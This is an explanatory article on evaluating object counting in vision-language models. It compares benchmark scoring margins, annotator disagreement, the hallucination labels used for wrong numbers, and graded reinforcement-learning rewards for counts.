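A model that gives two numbers, such as "13 or 14 people" for the street photograph, can get a different score on each benchmark, because each benchmark's program reduces the answer to one number in its own way:

- *VisualOverload* takes the last whole number in a counting answer, which is 14.
- CountQA uses a language model to extract the first number, which is 13.
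- UNICBench first looks for a number inside special answer tags, then for one at the very end of the reply, and otherwise takes the first number it finds. It would therefore read "13 or 14 people" as 13 but "13 or 14" as 14.

If the reference count is 14, the model's score depends on whether it wrote the word "people". A 10% margin would hide this problem because it accepts 13 for 14, but exact match would not hide it. None of these procedures can identify the model's answer as a correct range.

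### Does the margin change the ranking?

*See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a pathology study, tested whether its main result depended on the margin. Its 759 questions are about cells in microscope images of tissue. A typical question asks which part of an image contains the most cells of a certain type. The model must give both its answer and the counts behind it.

A reported count passes if it is within 10% of the reference count or within one cell, whichever allows the larger error. The team's main measure is the average share of necessary counts that fail in responses that choose the right answer and report all of those counts. Lower is better. At the 10% margin, the team's own model, ASPECT, scored 48.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.0%.

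The team then repeated the analysis with seven margins from 0% to 30%, keeping the floor of one cell throughout. Even the 0% setting therefore accepts a count that is off by one. ASPECT had the lowest share of failed counts at every margin. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 14.7 percentage points at 0% to 25.6 points at 30%.

This is good evidence that ASPECT's first place did not depend on choosing a 10% margin. But its lead was large at every setting, and the analysis does not cover true exact match. Models with similar scores can easily change rank, as the other benchmarks' published results show.

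In CountQA, OpenAI's o4-mini came second by exact match, followed by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a 5% or 10% margin, the order of these three models reversed:

| Model | Exact match | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.4% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6% | 36.8% | 46.5% |

The differences are smaller than the uncertainty Tamarapalli and colleagues give for each score (about 2.4 percentage points), so the benchmark can't reliably rank these models under any of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest under every rule.

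UNICBench shows larger changes in rank. InternVL3.5-241B and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the first two places under all three accuracy rules, but InternVL3.5-30B fell from third by exact match to eleventh with a 20% margin, while GPT-5 mini rose from ninth to third. It seems that GPT-5 mini made more near misses, whereas InternVL3.5-30B was more often either exactly right or far off. Someone choosing a model to estimate crowd sizes would prefer GPT-5 mini's errors, but could not see this difference from scores at a single margin.

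### A correct total with the wrong objects

All of the rules so far compare two totals, so they can't detect mistakes that cancel out, as in the example of the apples and tomatoes. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a real case by asking models to mark what they counted.

An October 2026 study gave models a tool for placing numbered dots anywhere on an image. A model could look at the marked image, add more dots and then give a total. A program compared the dots with the positions annotators had recorded. It classified each dot as on target, a duplicate on an object that already had a dot, or a "phantom" on no object. It also counted objects without a dot as omissions.

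If the model's answer equals its number of dots, then:

answer = on target + duplicates + phantoms

reference count = on target + omissions

The total is correct whenever the number of duplicates and phantoms equals the number of missed objects. In a photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 44 dots on target, one duplicate and one phantom, and missed two logs. It answered 46, which every rule in this section would accept. The model had answered 32 when asked for the number without marking the logs.

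For every 100 objects in the test images with recorded positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22.1 and added 1.4 duplicate dots and 22.4 phantom dots. Its total number of dots was therefore within 2% of the number of objects, even though more than a fifth of the objects had no matching dot.

Those figures probably overstate the mistakes. Annotators marked the approximate centre of each object in the photographs, so a dot on the end of a long log could be too far from the recorded position to match. The program would then count one phantom and one omission, which cancel out in the total. When the team allowed 50% more distance, the omissions fell from 22.1 to 16.4 and the phantoms from 22.4 to 13.7. Many mistakes remained, but their number depends on the distance allowed, just as accuracy depends on the margin.

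The dots would be poor evidence if a model first chose a total and then drew that many. To test this, the team secretly removed one correct dot after the model's first round of marking. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the missing object again in 84% of trials, which suggests it was using the dots to keep track. But marking rarely made the models more accurate. On photographs with two to ten objects, only one of nine models clearly improved.

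In a similar example from the pathology study, ASPECT reported 47 tumour cells in an image with 46, an error of 2%. But for the image's four horizontal bands, it reported 0, 4, 7 and 36 cells, while the reference counts were 0, 8, 28 and 10. It therefore chose the wrong band as the one with the most tumour cells.

A model can also describe a proportion correctly when both of its counts are wrong. For another image, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 12 lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, among 47 cells in one region. The reference counts were 7 and 29. Both ratios are about a quarter, so Gemini was correct to describe the proportion as low.

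Whether these mistakes matter depends on how someone will use the answer. A warehouse that only needs to know how many logs it has can use the correct total of 46, but a researcher who wants to find and identify each animal in a photograph also needs the right positions. The mistakes also cancel out only by luck, so a model that misses two objects and invents two in one picture may miss four and invent none in the next.

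### Scores in October 2026

Jia and colleagues also report recent exact-match scores on two kinds of photograph. PixMo-Count has two to ten objects per image, and people have verified its reference counts. It is an easy test, like the older benchmarks CountBench and TallyQA, which also focus on small counts. The photographs from FSC-147 are denser, with 8 to 80 objects. The study did not include HoloCount, a 2026 benchmark with more varied and difficult questions.

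Each model had to reply with a single number, using a low reasoning setting if it had one. The scores come from 90 PixMo-Count photographs and 100 from FSC-147.

| Model | PixMo-Count, exact match | FSC-147, exact match | FSC-147, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 12% | 10.8 |
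| Grok 4.5 | 58.9% | 14% | 12.5 |

The two Gemini models were clearly ahead on both sets, but differed by only three photographs on PixMo-Count. Asking Grok 4.5 to think step by step raised its PixMo-Count score from 58.9% to 76.7%, while the Gemini scores stayed the same. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are probably too low for the best models available in December 2026.

A 10% margin would hardly change the PixMo-Count scores, because it allows an error of one only when the reference count is ten. A rule that accepts any answer within one of the reference count would accept many of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong on about a quarter of the photographs, and its average error across all the photographs was 0.4, so its wrong answers were off by about one and a half objects on average.

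Accuracy fell sharply as the FSC-147 photographs became more crowded. On photographs with 61 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the reference count 22.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed by exact match on most of these photographs, but its average error was 5.5 objects, or about 8% of a typical count, which is within a 10% margin.

The wrong answers on the least crowded FSC-147 photographs were often much further off. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference count on 75% of the 20 photographs with 8 to 15 objects, but its average error across all 20 was 3.5, so the five wrong answers were off by an average of about 14 objects. Undercounting could hardly produce such large errors with at most 15 objects in a photograph, so the model must have greatly overcounted in some of them. One possible explanation is that it counted individual items where the annotators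 had counted groups, or included a second kind of object. Allowing a wider margin of error would not resolve such differences in what was counted.

### When the reference count is wrong

Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all 50 test images with up to 60 drawn dots, and it stayed at about 80% accuracy or better up to 150 dots. Its low score on photographs with 61 to 80 objects must therefore come from something other than the number alone. Real objects are harder to find because they overlap and vary in appearance, and some of the reference counts may also be wrong.

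The repeated photographs in FSC-147 illustrate how disagreement between annotators affects a score. If one copy of a photograph has a reference count of 16 and the other has 20, a model that answers 18 both times fails exact match on both. With a 10% margin, the answer is wrong for the first copy, where the error is 12.5%, and right for the second, where the error is exactly 10%. This difference comes entirely from the annotators' counts.

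A percentage margin can allow for small mistakes in large reference counts, but not for large mistakes. In the crowd photograph where annotators counted 439 people by including reflections, an answer of 272 would be 38% below the reference count. For counts below ten, a 10% margin doesn't allow for a mistake of one. If an annotator missed one of six people and recorded 5, a model that correctly answers 6 fails unless the rule always allows an error of at least one.

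The benchmarks use different methods to prevent such mistakes. CountQA's photographers counted the objects on the spot. They could walk around a pile or look behind an obstacle, then check that the same number could be counted in the photograph. This second check is essential when the question is about what the picture shows, because the on-the-spot count alone would be a scene count.

In UNICBench, two people annotated each item independently and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. Rong and colleagues describe the result as "100% annotation consistency", meaning that each question ended up with one agreed number. This consistency doesn't show that the number was correct, or how often the first two annotators had disagreed. The annotations in *Same Layout, Different Count* would look equally consistent after arbitration, although the first two annotators often disagreed.

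After testing all 37 models, Gavrikov and colleagues rechecked by hand the questions that only a few had answered correctly. This is an efficient way to find reference counts that are wrong when the models are right. It is less likely to find cases where the annotators and most of the models made the same mistake, such as counting a statue as a person. Correcting only the first kind of error raises the models' scores and still gives them credit for wrong answers that match the reference count.

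Disputable reference counts also limit how high an exact-match score can meaningfully go. Suppose a share *d* of the images has more than one defensible count, and a perfect counter happens to choose the stored number for a share *p* of those. Its expected score is:

expected score = 1 − *d* × (1 − *p*)

A perfect counter that agrees with the annotators on half of the disputable images will score 95% on a benchmark where 10% of the images are disputable, and 90% on one where 20% are. A model that scores 97% on the second benchmark may have been lucky or learned the annotators' habits from similar images, so its extra seven points don't mean that it counts better than the perfect counter. A score of 92% could leave room for improvement on the first benchmark but not on the second.

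This makes it hard to interpret Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92.2% on PixMo-Count. The model gave the stored answer for all 30 photographs with eight, nine or ten objects. Its seven mistakes were on two photographs with four objects, one with six and four with seven. If mistakes simply became more likely as the number of objects increased, they should have been concentrated at the top of the range.

Jia and colleagues saw similar dips for several models and suggest that the models may recognise familiar arrangements of objects instead of counting them one by one. But each number had only ten photographs, so a few difficult images or disputable reference counts could produce the same pattern. Rechecking the seven photographs would take a few minutes. If most of the stored counts are right, Gemini 3.1 Pro still makes mistakes on easy images, but if most are disputable, it has almost reached the highest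 score this set can measure.

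## When is a wrong number labelled a hallucination?

Counting benchmarks score a bare number, but models also put numbers into captions and longer answers. Annotators often label mistakes in such text as hallucinations, and many labelling schemes now include a category for wrong numbers. Most examples in these schemes are small counts, such as "three people" for a photograph of two. They give annotators little help in deciding how to label "31 people" when the photograph shows a crowd of about 30.

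### How wrong numbers became a category

Early labelling schemes focused on things a model had made up. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) collected 16,000 detailed annotations and described three kinds of hallucination: nonexistent objects, unfaithful descriptions and inaccurate relationships. A wrong count would presumably be an unfaithful description. The benchmark *AMBER* (2023) treated number as one of three kinds of attribute, along with state and action. Models generally did well on action but poorly on state and number, possibly because their training data contained more about what objects were doing than about how many there were.

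Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024) formally defined "number hallucination" in *Quantity Matters*. If an image shows *n* objects of some kind and the model reports *n*′, the answer is a hallucination whenever *n*′ ≠ *n*, however small the error. But they wrote that mistaking four cats for three "may be relatively acceptable", while mistaking four for ten is disastrous. To capture the size of errors, they reported the mean absolute error alongside measures of how often the models were right. Four models, all now obsolete, missed the reference count by 1.80 to 2.35 on average, compared with 3.56 for random guesses from one to ten.

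The strict definition was easier to apply because the dataset contained few crowds. Zhang and colleagues took their 20,200 questions from COCO and dropped those about objects that its annotators had grouped into a "crowd" segment. Few of the remaining questions had answers of ten or more, and the accuracy measures merged these into one category. An answer of 12 when there were 29 people was therefore a hallucination by definition, but presumably counted as correct in those measures.

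They also showed why a yes/no question is a poor test for number errors. When they asked whether an image contained a stated number of objects, and about half the stated numbers were wrong, the model InstructBLIP answered "yes" 98.4% of the time. It was right on 51.3% of the questions, barely better than chance. *GroundCount* (2026) still uses this format, studying "counting hallucinations" with a benchmark of 33,688 yes/no questions, some of them about counts. A "yes" to a false number shows that the model accepted it, but not what number the model would have given or how far off that number would have been.

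Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) added a number category to the error types in *ZINA* after a trial with 200 captions turned up frequent number errors. In the finished dataset, 211 annotators marked mistakes in 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, and 10.5% of the marked mistakes were about number. The share was 10.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.2% for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model. These are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't show which model miscounted more often.

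### What annotators are told about numbers

Under ZINA's instructions, annotators select any word that describes the image wrongly and assign it one of six categories. If a caption mentions "two red apples" and the image shows three, they select "two". The full instructions don't mention a margin of error, approximate numbers, vague quantifiers or an option for annotators who can't tell.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) labels whole sentences instead. An annotator marks each sentence of a caption correct, incorrect or unknown, and incorrect sentences also get an error type. The number type is for sentences that state the wrong number of objects or people, such as "three people" when two are present. One wrong number makes the entire sentence incorrect, even if the rest of it accurately describes the people's clothes, positions and actions.

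*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidelines. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced 18,400 of them. People wrote another 400 with deliberate mistakes, and the remaining 1,200 are translations of these into the other languages. Annotators highlight the smallest piece of text that would need to change, then label it as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or "other".

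The table compares the four sets of rules:

| Source | Rule or example for a wrong number | Margin | If the annotator can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantity Matters* | Any answer that differs from the reference count | Zero | Not applicable, because stored labels supply the count |
| ZINA | "Two" apples when there are three | None stated | No option provided |
| HalDec-Bench | "Three people" when two are present | None in the label definitions | Label the sentence "unknown" |
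| SHEEP | "Three people" when two are visible | None stated | Treat unverifiable facts as hallucinations; a comment box is available |

The wording also differs on which objects to count. SHEEP and *Quantity Matters* refer to visible objects, so the visible count applies. HalDec-Bench uses "present", which could mean either the visible count or the scene count. The two counts are the same for two people in plain view, but they could differ for a crate of cans whose lower layer is mostly hidden.

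### "More specific than it should be"

The SHEEP guidelines define a hallucination as text that is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be", given the image. An over-specific claim therefore counts even if it happens to be true. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model calls a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand". The annotator should mark the claim because nothing in the picture shows that the beach is in Thailand, even though it might be.

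"31 people" is a similar claim if careful viewers could defend any number from 27 to 34. But the guidelines contain no example of an over-specific number, so annotators have to notice the similarity themselves. Those who do must then choose a label. "Miscounting" is for an incorrect quantity of visible items, and nobody can show that 31 is incorrect. But one example under that label is a number attached to something "uncountable". This could mean a crowd that nobody can count, which would make "31" a miscount. It could instead mean substances such as sand or water, in which case the annotator might have to use "other", a label the guidelines discourage.

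The guidelines allow conclusions that the image strongly supports, such as naming Paris when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. An annotator might therefore accept "48 cans" for the two-layer crate with 30 visible cans, even though the miscounting label covers visible items.

Mickus and colleagues give two versions of their rule for hedged claims. In the main text, they write that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", because expressing uncertainty is desirable. Under the stricter rule in the guidelines, annotators leave the hedging phrase unmarked but check whether the image supports the claim that follows it. If a model outputs "It looks like there are 31 people", a reader of the main text might leave the whole sentence unmarked, while an annotator following the guidelines could still highlight "31". The labels probably reflect the stricter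 rule because annotators worked from the guidelines.

Neither version mentions "about". The phrases in the guidelines, such as "it seems" and "possibly", express doubt about a claim, whereas "about" changes the claim so that nearby numbers also make it true. An annotator who treats "about" as a hedge and checks only "30" could mark "about 30 people" as over-specific even when the full phrase is well supported.

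### Different instructions for the model judge

Mickus and colleagues also used Google's Gemma 3 27B as a judge to find answers likely to contain hallucinations. They report that its instructions closely match the human guidelines, but the two differ on points that affect quantity claims.

The judge's prompt defines a hallucination as text that contradicts the image. Unlike the human guidelines, it doesn't include text that is "more specific than it should be", and it has no rule for hedges. A judge following the prompt literally should therefore accept "31 people" for a crowd of 27 to 34, because the image doesn't contradict it. An annotator following the human guidelines could mark the same words.

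The prompt also includes an example missing from the human guidelines, "many people" for an image with only two. This shows that a vague quantifier can be a miscount, but it doesn't help the judge with borderline cases.

Gemma, the judge, labelled answers as miscounting or misread text much less often than as inventions or mischaracterizations. To balance one part of the dataset, the team therefore included every answer with either of the two rarer labels. Miscounts that Gemma had missed could still enter that part by chance, but the selection favoured mistakes that Gemma could recognise.

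In a separate test, the team counted Gemma's label as correct if at least one annotator had chosen it. Even by that lenient standard, Gemma was right on 66.4% of the human-written answers and 45.9% to 57.4% of each of the five models' answers. These figures cover all types of hallucination.

### How often annotators agree

Three annotators independently checked almost every answer in SHEEP. The team measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the question of whether an answer contains any hallucination, there are two options, so the formula reduces to:

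alpha = 1 − 2 × *D*

Here *D* is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. An alpha of 0.41 therefore means 29.5% of pairs disagreed and 70.5% agreed. The table converts the other figures for this question in the same way. Its last column gives alpha for the type of hallucination, using only answers in which every annotator found one.

| How the team chose the answers | Alpha for presence | Pairs that agree on presence | Alpha for type |
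|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers chosen at random | 0.41 | 70.5% | 0.43 |
| Model answers chosen with the judge | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

Two annotators with the same guidelines disagreed on almost three in ten model answers about whether the answer contained a hallucination. Agreement on the model answers also varied by language, with an alpha of 0.32 for French and 0.50 for Chinese. These figures combine all types of mistake, so they don't show whether annotators disagreed more or less about number claims than about other claims.

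Agreement may be higher on human-written answers because the writers had to make sure that a reader could discover each mistake from the image. They also had to include one mistake of a chosen type and aim for an equal mix of the four main types. These instructions produce many miscounts but favour clear ones. A writer who wants an obvious mistake will change two dogs to three, not 30 people to 31. The answers are useful for testing whether a detector can recognise a definite miscount, but they are probably a poor source of borderline cases.

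SHEEP records the share of annotators who marked each piece of text. If one of three annotators highlights "31", the dataset stores one-third instead of a majority verdict. This keeps information about disagreement that a yes or no would lose, but three people give only a rough estimate, and the value doesn't show why they disagreed. The annotator who marked "31" may have counted 29 people, or may have thought that nobody could know the number.

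### What happens to the "unknown" sentences

In HalDec-Bench, annotators label a claim "unknown" when they can't check it, for example because an object is too small to recognise or the sentence describes a smell. Saito and colleagues adapted this scheme from Gunjal and colleagues, and use it to exclude unreliable cases from evaluation. These exclusions left 104,300 scored sentences, of which 87,500 were correct and 16,800 incorrect.

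Among the sentences they kept, the researchers themselves checked any that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had labelled incorrect, and they settled all ambiguous cases. They later examined 539 sentences and judged 97% of the annotations to be correct. Excluding unknown sentences contributes to that reliability, because it keeps detectors from losing points for disagreeing with a guess.

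But excluding claims that annotators can't settle also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose a captioning model makes 100 number claims, 70 about simple scenes and 30 about crowds. Annotators find that seven of the claims about simple scenes are wrong. They can settle only ten of the crowd claims, five of which are wrong, and they label the other 20 unknown. The published error rate would be 12 out of 80, or 15%. If the unknown claims were wrong as often as the settled crowd claims, the rate for all 100 would be 22%. Exclusion would also reduce the share of crowd claims from 30% of all claims to 12.5% of the scored ones.

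The claims that remain aren't typical of crowded scenes either. If a photograph shows somewhere between 27 and 34 people, an annotator can safely label "200 people" incorrect and "dozens of people" correct, but "31 people" is most likely to be labelled unknown. The benchmark can therefore penalise a wildly wrong number for a crowd, but is less able to penalise a model that habitually invents exact numbers. The published statistics leave out the unknown sentences, so they don't show how many involved counts.

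*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) builds its test from the sentences that HalDec-Bench labelled incorrect, so it has the same exclusion. Its annotators explain each mistake in words and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it, often several boxes for a miscount. The boxes make a number label easier to check than a highlighted word does, because a second person can see which objects the annotator meant. Annotating "31 people" this way would be hard in an ambiguous crowd, because the annotator would have to explain why 31 is wrong without being able to give the right number.

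*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar rule for image generators, labelling a generated picture a hallucination only if its objects are clear enough to count and their number breaks a rule derived from the training images. If every hand in those images has five fingers, for example, a generated hand with six breaks the rule, but a blurred hand gets no label. The definition compares the count with a set of permitted numbers, which could contain more than one. None of the caption guidelines compare counts with such a set, although an admissible range would be one.

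### Can models find the number errors?

Saito and colleagues had 21 models score each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image. They calculated how reliably each model gave correct sentences higher scores than incorrect ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro did best with an average of 79.8, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9. Newer models have since replaced both.

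Errors of number and direction were the hardest to detect. A good detector gives wrong sentences low scores, but even advanced models tended to give relatively high scores to sentences with a wrong number or an object facing the wrong way. Sentences labelled unknown had already been removed, so the remaining number errors were ones that people had been able to confirm.

The results in GAVEL are more mixed. The models had to explain what was wrong with a caption. GPT-5 graded their explanations, and the team converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

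| Model | Explanations of quantity errors | Average for all types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52 | 62 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 48 | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46 | 54 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 44 |

The four open models did worse on quantity than they did on average, but the two OpenAI models did slightly better. Mistakes may be easier to find in a test made from captions that people have already judged wrong. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations, and Saito and colleagues found that models tend to favour text they wrote.

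The grading rules don't cover numbers, so the score depends on how large an error the judge, GPT-5, tolerates. If an annotator wrote that there were 12 chairs and a model's explanation gives 11, GPT-5 could treat this as a minor difference and give four points out of five, or it could mark the explanation wrong.

Using a model to select training examples can also hide number errors. For GAVEL's training set, GPT-5 mini scored captions on how well they matched their images, and only low-scoring captions went to human annotators. If the model missed a miscount and gave the caption a high score, no annotator saw that caption. The detectors are weak on numbers, so subtle miscounts are probably rarer in that training set than in ordinary captions.

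### Three claims about one crowd

Suppose a photograph shows people on a quay, and any count from 27 to 34 is admissible because some heads are partly hidden. Three models output "31 people", "about 30 people" and "dozens of people". "31" matches one of the eight admissible counts. "About 30" matches seven if "about" means within 10%, and all eight if it means within 20%. "Dozens" matches all eight if it means at least 24.

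The table shows the verdicts that follow most naturally from each set of rules, using a reference count of 29 where the rules need one:

| Rules | "31 people" | "about 30 people" | "dozens of people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantity Matters* | Hallucination | Hallucination if read as 30 | No number to compare |
| SHEEP, human guidelines | Hallucination, because it is over-specific | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
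| SHEEP, model judge | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| HalDec-Bench | Unknown, so not scored | Correct | Correct |
| ZINA | Depends on the annotator's own count | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The same statement, "31 people", can thus be labelled a hallucination, accepted or left unscored. If each defensible count were equally likely to be the reference count, the rule in *Quantity Matters* would label "31" a hallucination seven times out of eight.

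In ZINA, the decision depends on one person's count. An annotator who counts 31 will leave the number alone, and one who counts 29 will probably mark it. Wada and colleagues also want annotators to be able to replace each marked piece of text with a correction, but here the second annotator would replace one disputable number with another, so "about 30" would be a better correction.

Mickus and colleagues say they assess whether an answer is correct, not whether it is complete, so "about 30" gets no credit in their labels for being more informative than "dozens".

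### One label for every size of mistake

A strict rule has clear advantages for small counts. If two dogs are in plain view, "three dogs" is wrong by 50%, and annotators can mark it as an error without calculating or discussing margins. They can learn the rule from one example and apply it in any language.

A strict rule can also catch invented precision. Someone who reads "31 people" will reasonably assume that the model counted them. If the model only estimated about 30 and chose a nearby number, the claim is misleading even if 31 is correct. A rule that accepts every number close to the reference count would miss this. The strict rule in *Quantity Matters* catches it only when the invented number differs from the reference count, whereas the SHEEP definition can catch it even when the two match.

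A model can also give a slightly wrong number because it followed the prompt instead of the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) first selects images in which a model counts the objects correctly, then asks the model to describe a larger number of them in the same image. If a model has correctly counted three waterlilies but describes four when the prompt mentions four, it has followed the prompt, and "hallucination" describes the error well even though the answer is off by only one. A single caption wouldn't reveal the cause, because a model that had miscounted could also write "four".

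A strict label does not separate small errors from large ones, and this disadvantage is clearer with larger numbers. For the people on the quay, "35 people" is one above the highest defensible count and "64 people" is 30 above it. SHEEP, ZINA and HalDec-Bench would all give the two claims the same label. A model that always misses by one could therefore have the same hallucination rate as a model that always misses by 30.

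*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduces a dataset in which people gave each hallucinated piece of text a type and a severity score, not just a yes-or-no label. The types are object, attribute and relationship, with none specifically for wrong numbers, but a severity score could distinguish "35" from "64".

The line between hallucinated and truthful text is often unclear, so *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) provides 150,000 examples for training detectors to estimate the probability that each word is a hallucination. According to Wada and colleagues, the mistakes in these examples are artificial. The estimated probabilities therefore needn't match how much people would disagree about a real crowd.

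Severity measures how wrong a count is, and confidence measures how certain it is that the count is wrong. "35 people" is certainly outside the range but only slightly wrong. "31 people" may be exactly right, but the picture can't support it. A severity score alone might treat the two as almost equally harmless, while a confidence score alone would group "35" with "64".

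## What do models learn when nearly right counts are rewarded?

Hallucination labels and severity scores describe answers a model has already given, but developers can also use scores to change its future answers through reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The model therefore learns whatever gets the highest reward on average, which may not be what the developers wanted.

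### Three rewards for counting 500 people

The simplest reward is 1 for the reference count and 0 for any other answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this gives a model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. The model always gets 0 for answering "I can't tell", whereas a guess might be right.

A developer can instead accept every answer in a wide band. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdVLM-R1*, describe an earlier reward of this kind, which gives 1 to any count with a relative error below 50%. They replace it with a graded reward:

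reward = 1.5 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*, if the relative error is below 0.5

reward = 0, otherwise

As before, *y* is the reference count and *ŷ* is the model's answer. The model also gets one point for using the required answer format, and the graded reward goes above 1 so that accuracy matters more than format. The table shows what five answers earn when the reference count is 500 people.

| Answer | Relative error | All or nothing | Wide band | Graded |
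|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | 48% | 0 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 480 | 4% | 0 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 500 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 740 | 48% | 0 | 1 | 1.02 |

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues generated eight answers per picture and calculated an "advantage" for each one:

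advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group contains only the answers 260, 500 and 740. Under the wide band, all three have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about accuracy. Under the graded reward, 500 has an advantage of 1.41 and the other two have −0.71. The all-or-nothing reward produces the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

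The graded reward helps when no answer is exactly right. If the three answers are 260, 480 and 740, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all of them, but the graded reward is still highest for 480. Groups with no exact answer would be common for large crowds. If a model's answers for 500 people had the 23% spread of human glance estimates, fewer than 3% of groups of eight would include 500.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar objects

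Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5-VL model on 3,803 images of sheep seen from the air, video game characters, pedestrians, wheat heads and cars. They tested the models on 100 other images of each kind and on 100 images of manatees, which were not in the training set. For comparison, they trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the stored answers directly.

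The table gives the mean absolute error. The "familiar" columns average the results for the five kinds of object in the training set.

| Training | 3B model, familiar | 3B model, manatees | 7B model, familiar | 7B model, manatees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 11.0 | 113.9 | 11.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.2 | 8.2 | 31.4 | 7.9 |
| Wide band | 37.1 | 8.9 | 44.6 | 9.9 |
| Graded reward | 28.6 | 7.8 | 27.3 | 8.2 |

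On familiar objects, the graded reward gave the lowest average error for both models. Most of its advantage was on crowded images. For images with more than 50 objects, it reduced the 7B model's error from 59.2 with supervised fine-tuning to 50.8, but for images with up to 20 objects, the error hardly changed (2.7 against 2.4).

The graded reward was no better than supervised fine-tuning at counting manatees overall. GPT-4o, without this training, was off by only 5.8 manatees on average, although it was far worse on the familiar objects. The training therefore seems to have taught the models more about the five kinds of scene than about counting in general.

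Wang and colleagues call their baseline a "standard 0/1 accuracy reward", but it gives full credit to any count within the wide band. Their experiment shows that rewarding 260 and 500 equally is a poor way to train a model. It does not compare the graded reward with exact match.

The trained model's answers were still off by about a quarter of the true count on average. They varied less than the true counts and clustered on certain values. By comparison, a person estimating at a glance, without bias and with a 23% spread, would be off by about 18% on average.

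### Three for two earns nothing

The graded formula is much stricter for small counts. If a picture shows two dogs, an answer of one or three has a relative error of exactly 50% and earns 0, the same as an answer of thirty. The graded reward is therefore all or nothing when there are only one or two objects. But if a picture shows 500 people, an answer of 740 earns 1.02, more than two-thirds of the maximum.

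Strict scoring suits small, clear counts, but a model that often counts three dogs when there are two gets no credit for being closer than a model that counts ten. The formula is also undefined for pictures with none of the requested objects, because it would divide by zero.

Later projects have tried other shapes. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *REC-RL*, use a bell-shaped curve, exp(−20 × relative error²), and keep the cut-off at 50%. Mondal, Nag and Dutta (2026), in *ABACUS*, use exp(−relative error), which has no cut-off. Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, give full marks for an exact count but at most half marks for anything else:

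reward for a wrong count = ½ × max(0, 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / max(*y*, 1))

The next table gives the reward for four wrong answers as a share of what an exact answer would earn.

| Reward | 3 for 2 | 6 for 5 | 480 for 500 | 260 for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wide band | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CrowdVLM-R1 | 0% | 87% | 97% | 68% |
| REC-RL | 0% | 45% | 97% | 1% |
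| ABACUS | 61% | 82% | 96% | 62% |
| Technical drawings | 25% | 40% | 48% | 26% |

Only the last two give any credit for "three dogs". The ABACUS curve also gives substantial credit for large errors, so an answer of zero for 500 people scores 37%. The rule for technical drawings keeps a clear gap between the scores for right and wrong answers, which suits drawings where the number of bolt holes is certain.

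Of these projects, *REC-RL* has the most direct comparison. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to count objects that fit a description, such as cars driving to the left, and used the CrowdVLM-R1 reward as their baseline. With the 3B model, switching only the reward curve to the bell-shaped one made almost no difference on one set of images (an average error of 5.68 instead of 5.65) and helped slightly on another (5.62 instead of 5.86). So there is little evidence that the exact shape of the curve matters much, at least among curves that reward closer answers more.

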